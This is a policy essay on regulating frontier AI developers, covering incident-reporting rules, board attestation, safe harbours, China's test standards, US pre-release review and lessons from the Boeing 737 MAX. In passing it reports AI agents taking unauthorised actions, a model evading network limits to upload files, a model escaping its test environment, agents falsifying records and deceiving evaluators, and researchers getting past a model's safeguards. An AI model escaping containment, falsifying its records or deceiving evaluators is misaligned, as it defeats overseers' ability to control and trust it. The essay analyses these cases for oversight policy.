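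GovAI also wants more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something. When Hugging Face announced its breach, it didn't know whose models were responsible. Identifying agents needs a shared technical rule, since one company's board can't make a rival's agents identifiable. Matias and Zhang raise a related problem with models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't see what happens on other people's machines. They would extend reporting to other companies that supply or deploy the model.

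Detailed rules should also set the deadlines. The Frontier Model Forum warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if they are set on the assumption that the company already knows the cause. This is a good reason not to require the cause in the first notice, but it isn't a reason to delay that notice. The law can require the basic facts within days and the explanation within weeks.

### Records, investigation and correction

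The case for detailed rules is strongest for record-keeping, because a company decides what to keep before it knows what it will need. GovAI recommends specifying which data developers must preserve. AI systems may behave differently when someone repeats a test, so investigators can't count on reproducing an incident later, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

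If Anthropic had automatically deleted its test logs after 30 days, the record of the false tip to the Philadelphia police would have disappeared on 17 August, six weeks before anyone at the company found it. A conscientious director who ordered staff in September to save all logs would have been too late. A rule requiring companies to keep logs would avoid this problem, but some logs contain personal data that privacy law may require companies to delete.

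Serious incidents need an investigator who does not work for the company. GovAI recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and notes that the EU doesn't require them. A board can order an inquiry, but may then be judging its own oversight, and METR's experience at OpenAI showed how much a company can limit outsiders it invites. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes an independent agency that would look for root causes and recommend fixes. Detailed rules can't replace such an agency, but they can specify when it must be called in.

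An internal investigation is more realistic for the many smaller incidents, and it benefits more from a responsible executive than from a form, because someone has to compare what different teams saw and make the teams spend time on it. OpenAI's teams had separate warnings in May, June and July, and filling in a form would not have connected them.

The same is true of correcting the problem. Lawmakers can't prescribe a repair for a failure nobody has seen before, and the right response may be to stop an expensive test, which engineers usually don't have the authority to do. GovAI would require developers to plan how to fix failures, with follow-up to make sure they do it and arrangements to share the lessons with other developers. The rule should set a deadline for the plan, and the plan should name the executive who will carry it out.

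The FRONTIER Act already has a version of this for very large developers. After a verifier recommends changes, the company has 14 days to say in writing what it will do, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether that response is adequate. Congress could apply the same timetable to incidents at smaller developers.

### One incident under three laws

Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased model when it runs out of storage and uploads its working files to another company's file-sharing site. An on-call engineer sees the unexpected traffic and closes the alert as a setup error. Nobody is hurt. Nine days later, a researcher reads the transcript and realises that the model had deliberately looked for a way around its network limits.

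Under a rules-only approach, the company must notify the authority and the owner of the outside system within 72 hours of any employee seeing that a model sent data outside its test. It must explain the cause by day 30. Only the company can be fined.

**Board duty only.** The board must make sure the company detects serious loss of control and reports it promptly. One named director is accountable.

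**Rules with board attestation.** The rules are the same, but a named executive who answers to the board gets a copy of the first notice. The executive also signs the day-30 report, which must cover what the company searched and what it has changed.

| Day | Rules only | Board duty only | Rules with board attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The engineer sees the traffic, which starts the deadline. | The engineer sees the traffic, thinks it trivial and tells nobody. | The engineer sees the traffic, which starts the deadline. |
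| 3 | The authority and the site's owner learn that data left the test. The notice blames a probable setup error. | Nobody beyond the engineer knows. | The authority, the site's owner and the named executive all receive the notice. |
| 9 | The research team learns the real cause. | The research team learns the real cause and tells the director if it seems serious. | The research team learns the real cause and corrects what it told the executive. |
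| 30 | The authority learns the cause, perhaps in one sentence. | The authority has a full account or nothing, depending on what the director decided. | The authority has a signed account of the cause, the search for similar cases and the repair. |

The first notice is wrong about the cause but still useful. The site's owner can look for the files, and an authority that gets three similar notices from other developers in the same month has a reason to ask questions. Under the board duty, a very good director might order a check of every recent test on day 10 and tell the authority the next day. But officials who hear nothing can't distinguish a careful company that had no incidents from a company that ignored this incident.

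Attestation has its effect between days 9 and 30. An executive who is about to sign has a reason to ask whether other models did the same thing. Attestation also creates a temptation to stop looking, since an executive can honestly sign a report that omits what nobody found. The form should therefore ask what the company searched. The signature should be required on the later report, because an executive who had to vouch for the first notice might delay it until the cause was clear.

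The evidence from company accounts suggests modest expectations for the signature itself, and all three designs fail if nobody sees the traffic.

Under California's current law, the company would probably owe no report. The FRONTIER Act would require one if the upload counts as loss of control. The company's lawyers could argue that the 72 hours began on day 9, which would make the report due on day 12. By the same argument, Moran's bill would make it due on day 16, unless the company could use the exception for tests designed to provoke such behaviour. Both bills count the deadline from when the company believes something reportable happened, whereas the hypothetical rule counts it from when somebody sees data leave, which is much harder to dispute.

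### Would officials drown in trivial reports?

If the list of reportable incidents is short, reports probably won't overwhelm officials. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar article by a security company executive, says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions in training or tests between July and October 2026, and that about half reached an outside party. The executive thinks the true number is over 80. California alleges that OpenAI alone told state investigators of more than 80. If each of the four companies had that many, officials would have about 320 reports to read, compared with some 110,000 a month for medical devices.

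A badly written trigger could require too many reports. METR found that agents had falsified parts of their record in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. If every attempt to deceive an evaluator is reportable, as Moran's bill seems to say, a single test with a thousand similar transcripts would produce around 70 reports. Companies could instead list minor events in a quarterly log and send separate notices only for the few that cross an outside boundary or disable a control. Matias and Zhang also recommend infrastructure to make reporting cheaper.

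### Would companies be incriminating themselves?

Developers might delay reports or leave out details if what they disclose could be used against them, which is the reason for a safe harbour. GovAI recommends piloting one to encourage candid, early reports, and Kolt and colleagues propose protection from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. Moran's bill has the most developed version. Under it, courts and agencies could not use a report, or material created solely to prepare it, as evidence against the developer that filed it. Governments could not use the information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it.

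There are three exceptions. Officials may use the information to respond to a risk to national security or public safety, and to enforce the reporting law. People can still hold the developer liable with evidence they obtained independently. In the example, the file-sharing company could sue using its own server logs, but not the developer's report.

In the earlier calculation, an honest report had a one in five chance of leading to a £500,000 penalty, so the penalty for concealment had to exceed £1 million to deter it. If a safe harbour cut that chance to one in twenty, the expected penalty for reporting honestly would fall from £100,000 to £25,000, and a concealment penalty just above £250,000 would be enough.

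Moran's wording would need some changes to work with attestation. It protects the developer but doesn't clearly protect an executive who signs the report. The ban on using reports "to regulate" is also too broad. If a company's reports showed that its test environments kept leaking, officials should be able to require better environments without first arguing that the public safety exception applies.

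A better safe harbour would protect the company and the people who sign its reports, but only for honest reports filed on time. It would not cover the destruction of records. It should protect the report but not the underlying facts, or a company could make its worst evidence unusable by sending it to the government first. Nobody has tested such a scheme on frontier developers, so GovAI's suggestion of a pilot makes sense.

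### Could reports teach attackers?

A full account of how a model escaped could help someone attack the same software, and a government database of every developer's unrepaired weaknesses would be an attractive target for hackers. Under the FRONTIER Act, only officials who need the information can see the reports, and only anonymous totals are published, once a year starting in 2028. Moran's bill exempts reports from public records laws.

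Those protections are sensible for technical details, but total secrecy would stop other developers from learning anything. The authority could send the details to other developers quickly and in confidence, then publish a plain account once the affected companies have repaired the flaw. Security researchers already work roughly this way, as OpenAI did when it told a software maker about the flaw its agents had found. Much of what the public needs to know would also be of little use to an attacker, such as the date of an incident, how long the company took to notice it, and whether the company told the people affected.

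## Which approach suits approval before release?

Detailed rules are well suited to setting which models need approval, what evidence the developer submits and how long the reviewer has. They are much less suited to the decision itself, because nobody can yet say what test result would make a new model safe enough to release. Someone has to make that judgement, and the law can specify who makes it and what penalties they face for carelessness. China relies mostly on written tests and the United States mostly on officials' discretion, while American aviation law lets manufacturers do much of the checking themselves.

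### Two ways to be wrong

A company that files an unnecessary incident report wastes a few hours. Approval is a yes-or-no decision about what a model will do after release, and a mistake in either direction can do serious harm. Approving a dangerous model can get people hurt, while holding back a safe one loses the developer sales and denies users its benefits. Wrongly holding back a model is also hard to notice, since nobody sees what it would have done.

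Suppose a delay costs C, the possible harm would cost H, and p is the chance of harm that the delay would prevent. The delay saves p × H on average, so it is worthwhile when

> p > C ÷ H

If a delay costs $50 million and the harm would cost $1 billion, the delay is worth its cost when it removes more than a 5% chance of harm. Removing an 8% chance saves $80 million on average, which is more than the delay costs. Removing a 2% chance saves only $20 million, so releasing the model now is cheaper.

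The case for delaying a release depends on how much the extra testing would reduce the chance of harm, so better tests make delay more worthwhile. If a model has a 10% chance of causing the harm, and another month of testing would find and fix the problem only three times in ten, the month reduces that chance by 3 percentage points, which is too little to justify its $50 million cost. A test that caught the problem six times in ten would reduce it by 6 points and justify the same delay.

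The answer also depends on whose losses are counted. A developer pays the whole $50 million but might bear only a fifth of the harm, or $200 million, while other people bear the rest. Its own threshold would then be 25%. If the chance of harm is between 5% and 25%, the company gains by releasing the model, but everyone else loses more than it gains. Personal penalties for directors would narrow the gap between the two thresholds.

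Moving the decision from the company to the government may replace one bias with its opposite, since the public will blame an official for a disaster but not for a product that arrived late. An official who gives the harm from delay only a tenth of its real weight would hold the model back over a 0.5% chance of disaster.

Nobody can measure p precisely for a new model, and for a harm of $100 billion the threshold would be 0.05%, far below anything current tests can detect. The rule is still useful if the person who approves a release has to write down their estimate, the evidence for it and the cost of waiting, because others can later use that record to judge whether the decision was reasonable at the time.

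### China's written tests

Chinese law requires a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for public generative AI services that could shape opinion or mobilise people. According to SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) sets the standard for that assessment. This technical document from TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards, gives numbers for almost everything it covers.

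| What the company tests | Source of the sample | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | All the training data | 4,000 items | 96% free of the listed risks |
| Training data, with software | All the training data | 10% of the data | 98% free of the listed risks |
| The model's answers | A bank of at least 2,000 questions | 1,000 questions | 90% free of the listed risks |
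| Questions it should refuse | A bank of at least 500 | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions it should answer | A bank of at least 500 | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

A national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), replaced this guidance in November 2025. It keeps the same counts and pass marks, though most now appear in an appendix of reference methods.

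The two refusal tests are well designed because they count both answers the model should have refused and refusals of questions it should have answered. A company can't pass by making its model refuse everything, since the model must also answer harmless questions about subjects such as Chinese history, health and occupations.

TC260's tests measure only the content a model generates. The 31 listed risks include incitement to subvert state power, ethnic discrimination, copyright infringement and inaccurate medical information. TC260 also tells companies to pay close attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help make biological weapons, but sets no tests for these risks. A model that would break out of its test environment, as an OpenAI model did in July 2026, could still score 100%.

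The numbers are also easy to game, because the company writes its own question bank and may carry out the assessment itself. The bank must contain at least 50 questions on each of 17 risks and 20 on each of the other 14, or 1,130 in total. The company can choose the remaining 870. If it picks questions that its model always answers well, the model needs only 930 good answers to the other 1,130, or 82%, to average 90% overall.

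A model can also fail a whole subject. Seven of the risks concern harm to individuals, such as defamation and breaches of privacy. At 20 questions each, they make up 7% of the smallest permitted bank, so a model could get all 140 wrong and still average 93%. The refusal tests wouldn't necessarily reveal this, because their questions don't have to cover those seven risks.

Another danger is that companies may train a model on the same questions used to assess it. The 2025 standard suggests that companies use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. That is sensible, but if the same questions appear in the final assessment, the score shows how well the model learned them and gives little evidence of how it will handle new ones. Companies must update their banks every month, which helps only if the new questions are different enough from the old ones.

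China has also added sign-off by named people to its detailed rules. Under the 2024 document, at least three people in positions of responsibility, including the company's legal representative, had to sign an assessment that the company carried out itself. However, a signatory could honestly vouch for the assessment without believing that the tests covered the most serious dangers.

The approach has advantages. A start-up can read the list and know what it has to do, and an official without AI expertise can check whether a question bank contains 2,000 questions. But CSET, which translated the 2025 standard into English, doubts that the authorities can enforce its stricter parts, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and update their models often.

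### American review without published rules

No American statute lets the government license AI models. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary framework, under which developers could give officials access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", according to IAPS, an AI policy think tank. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the order set no deadline for the government's reply and left developers little room to challenge a designation.

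Defining a covered model is hard. Nguyen notes in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* that a model can look unremarkable when tested alone and become a powerful hacking tool once somebody connects it to other software. A fixed threshold would miss such a model, which is an argument for some discretion. The executive order also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or "preclearance".

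Ten days later the Commerce Department showed how much pressure it could apply anyway when it used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Anthropic had as little as 90 minutes to comply. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, and they stayed off for 19 days.

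The order reportedly came after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to perform forbidden cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic replied that other models on the market could already do the same, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed. An anonymous White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

Anthropic gave the government a preview of its model before release and worked with officials to reduce the risks, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The government still used export controls to restrict foreign access to the model, which the United States had never done before with a frontier model. A developer could conclude that showing officials a model early doesn't prevent later restrictions. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious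 activity and coordinate with officials on future models. They negotiated those terms in private, so other developers still don't know what would satisfy the government.

OpenAI next released GPT-5.6, on 26 June, only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. It said the government had requested the limited release. According to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the administration approved a broad launch 12 days later. The article argues that no single step amounted to a licence but that together they did, because the White House was now deciding what standard a model must meet, who could have it early and when the public could use it.

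The Center for American Progress is a left-leaning think tank and a critic of Trump, but its view isn't confined to the left. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the supposedly voluntary programme as an involuntary system of preapproval. Adam Conner, who wrote the Center's article, again calls the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published by Lawfare in October. He notes that outsiders couldn't tell which models the framework covered, who had read it, or whether a developer could also share a model with a foreign government, because the White House had not published it.

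The system seems to be licensing in practice, though it lacks the published conditions, decision deadline and way to appeal that normally make a licence useful to the company that holds it. Officials finished the framework in August but shared it with only a few companies, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that had read it were the big ones, and that open-source developers were largely left out.

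Some secrecy is reasonable, because a developer that doesn't know the test questions can't train its model on them. This avoids the main weakness of the Chinese tests. But officials can hide the questions without hiding who has to take the test. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, compares this with encryption, where export rules have long stated publicly which key lengths trigger a review, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified.

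### What Washington may do next

The latest changes give boards a role, but only through a voluntary agreement. At the end of September six companies signed a White House accord on independent audits and internal controls. Duball describes it as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. On 3 December officials met the signatories to set dates. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of the milestones CNA lists would give the committee power to stop a release.

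The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November by Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would go further. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model and information about its training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would have 30 days to review the model and could take 30 more. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

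This would be a licence with a time limit on the review. The break-even rule applies separately to each month of review, so if a month costs the developer $50 million and the harm is $1 billion, extending the review to a second month is worthwhile only if that month alone would reduce the chance of harm by at least 5 percentage points. The NSA should therefore have to say what it expects to learn from the extra time.

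What happens when the agency misses its review deadline matters just as much. If the model can then be released, an understaffed agency approves by default the models it had no time to examine. If the model has to wait, the same shortage could keep a safe model off the market indefinitely. Gottheimer and Lawler chose the first option, which protects developers from delay but makes safety depend partly on the NSA's budget. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power, by contrast, lets officials hold back models they already believe to be extremely dangerous.

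The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Democrats will then control both chambers, but it is still unclear what any AI legislation would look like.

### What the Boeing 737 MAX shows about delegation

An AI regulator would probably have to delegate much of the testing to developers, because they have the models, the computers and most of the specialists. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has delegated in this way for decades. It must approve a new airliner's design before airlines can carry passengers in it, but it doesn't have the staff to check every part. It therefore authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking on its behalf, while the manufacturer continues to pay them.

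The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX this way in March 2017. The plane had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The software acted on a reading from a single sensor. During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful and extended it to low speeds.

The FAA officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not learn of this change in time. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the officials about it. As a result, the officials' report and the pilots' manuals left out MCAS. Boeing had a financial reason to keep training requirements low, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if the airline's pilots needed simulator training. Prosecutors charged one of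 the two technical pilots with fraud, but a jury acquitted him.

In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading led the MCAS software on a Lion Air 737 MAX to push down the plane's nose repeatedly, until it crashed into the sea and killed 189 people. The FAA again had to decide whether to impose a delay, this time by grounding planes already in service. In December its analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix the software. The agency had told pilots how to respond to the fault, and it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. In March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157.

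Boeing's directors were the other possible check. Shareholders sued them, and in September 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed the claim for failure of oversight to proceed. The shareholders alleged, and the court had to assume at that stage, that:

- no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the audit committee concentrated on financial risks;
- the board set aside no regular time to discuss safety;
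- managers had no duty to bring safety problems to the board, and their reports on the MAX were mostly about production and sales;
- after the first crash, the directors treated it largely as a problem of public relations.

The first three supported a claim that the board had no system for learning about its most important risk. The fourth supported a separate claim that the directors had ignored a warning. Shareholders also had to show bad faith, and most claims of this kind fail on that requirement. The judge found enough evidence of bad faith for that stage of the case because there were signs that the directors knew their oversight was inadequate. These included one director's public statements describing safety monitoring that the board had not done.

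Boeing pointed to the FAA's approval of the plane, but the court did not accept this as a substitute for the board's own oversight, just as inspections had not excused Blue Bell's directors. Otherwise, when approval is delegated, the regulator can rely on the company's engineers while the directors rely on the regulator's certificate. The case settled before trial. Insurers paid $237.5 million, and Boeing agreed to add a director with experience in aviation safety.

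Fear of such a suit didn't prevent the crashes. The FAA approved the plane in 2017, when hardly any claim of this kind had succeeded, and the ruling came more than four years later. The ruling now gives directors a better reason to ask about safety, but the suit still compensates shareholders and does nothing directly for passengers.

Congress responded in 2020 with rules that protect the people who do the delegated work. Manufacturers must now disclose information about safety-critical systems to the FAA, the FAA approves the employees who act on its behalf, and managers may not pressure those employees. Lawmakers could copy all three rules for AI without deciding what counts as a safe model. The ban on pressure would prohibit a developer from punishing an evaluator for telling the regulator about a bad result. One of OpenAI's dismissed safety researchers says something close to this happened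 to him over his contacts with METR.

The comparison has limits. Engineers understood sensors and flight controls well enough in 2017 to know that relying on one sensor was risky, so better information would probably have led the FAA to a better decision. But an AI regulator could receive every test result and still not know what a model will do once millions of people use it.

### Principles first, rules later

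Schuett and colleagues, who propose starting with principles and adding rules later, make the most developed argument about how to regulate under that kind of ignorance. Before releasing a model, a developer might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough. Regulators would judge the argument, order changes where it fell short, and perhaps keep staff permanently in the developer's offices.

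They don't apply this to what developers must tell the government. They think lawmakers can already be specific there, partly because companies have reasons to withhold that information. For testing, they would require a developer to evaluate its models, involve outsiders and use the results when deciding on release, but would not specify the method. The best way to draw out a model's hidden abilities differs from one model to the next, and its developer usually knows the model best.

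Their argument rests on seven assumptions, and the events of 2026 have tested most of them.

| Assumption | Does it hold in late 2026? |
|---|---|
| **A.** Risks are poorly understood and change quickly. | **Yes.** OpenAI's own incident responders did not grasp what its agents were doing for weeks. |
| **B.** Many safety practices are still new. | **Mostly.** Nobody has a reliable test for a safe release, but the federal guidance of October 2026 lists concrete practices for containing and recording agents. |
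| **C.** Developers are best placed to invent safety practices. | **Mostly.** They have the models and the staff, though outsiders have found important failures, including the way around Fable 5's safeguards. |
| **D.** Developers' incentives differ from the public interest. | **Yes.** OpenAI itself has asked for shared standards so that cautious companies don't fall behind. |
| **E.** Regulators have limited expertise and information. | **Yes.** In the United States, the main testing centre is small and has no permanent leader. |
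| **F.** Regulators are better at assessing companies' practices than at writing detailed rules. | **Doubtful in the United States.** Officials have shown little public evidence that they can assess a model reliably. |
| **G.** Developers can cope with legal uncertainty. | **Only the largest.** Anthropic survived a 19-day shutdown of its best models, which could ruin a smaller company. |

The argument depends most on assumption F. A reviewer has to know enough to spot a bad plan, even though judging a plan is usually easier than writing one. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's testing centre still gets only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has stopped publishing its research. Officials may be doing better work in secret, and the NSA has far more resources. But officials saw Fable 5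 before its release and acted against it only after Amazon's researchers had reportedly found the flaw.

Schuett and colleagues anticipated this and said governments urgently needed to build up their expertise. The United States has in effect adopted the broad principle without the close supervision meant to accompany it. A vague duty with weak supervision leaves the decision to the company, and sometimes to whichever official happens to be concerned at the time.

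Assumption D also supports their case less than it seems to, as they acknowledge. If companies can't be trusted, lawmakers might want strict rules because companies will abuse their freedom, or broad principles because companies will exploit gaps in strict rules. The Chinese question banks show how easily a company could exploit such gaps.

Weak regulators are still not a good reason to copy the Chinese pass marks. Schuett and colleagues say that detailed rules would suit a field where adequate safety measures already exist, people outside the companies can improve on them, and legal certainty is a main aim. American nuclear regulation began with detailed rules and became more flexible later, so the order they recommend, with flexibility first, isn't the only possible one. Of the three conditions, frontier AI most clearly fails to meet the first, because a law can't require safety measures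 that nobody has invented.

A statute can set rules for the parts of approval that don't depend on knowing which models are safe. It could set a public trigger for review, a deadline for submitting the safety case and a date for the government's decision, and require officials to give written reasons for a refusal. It could also make one named director sign the decision to release, along with the estimate of risk and the evidence behind it, and punish that director for leaving out a bad result. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without any such law, but outsiders still don't know who decided or on what evidence. A signed record would give them that information, and would give officials with little expertise something specific to check.
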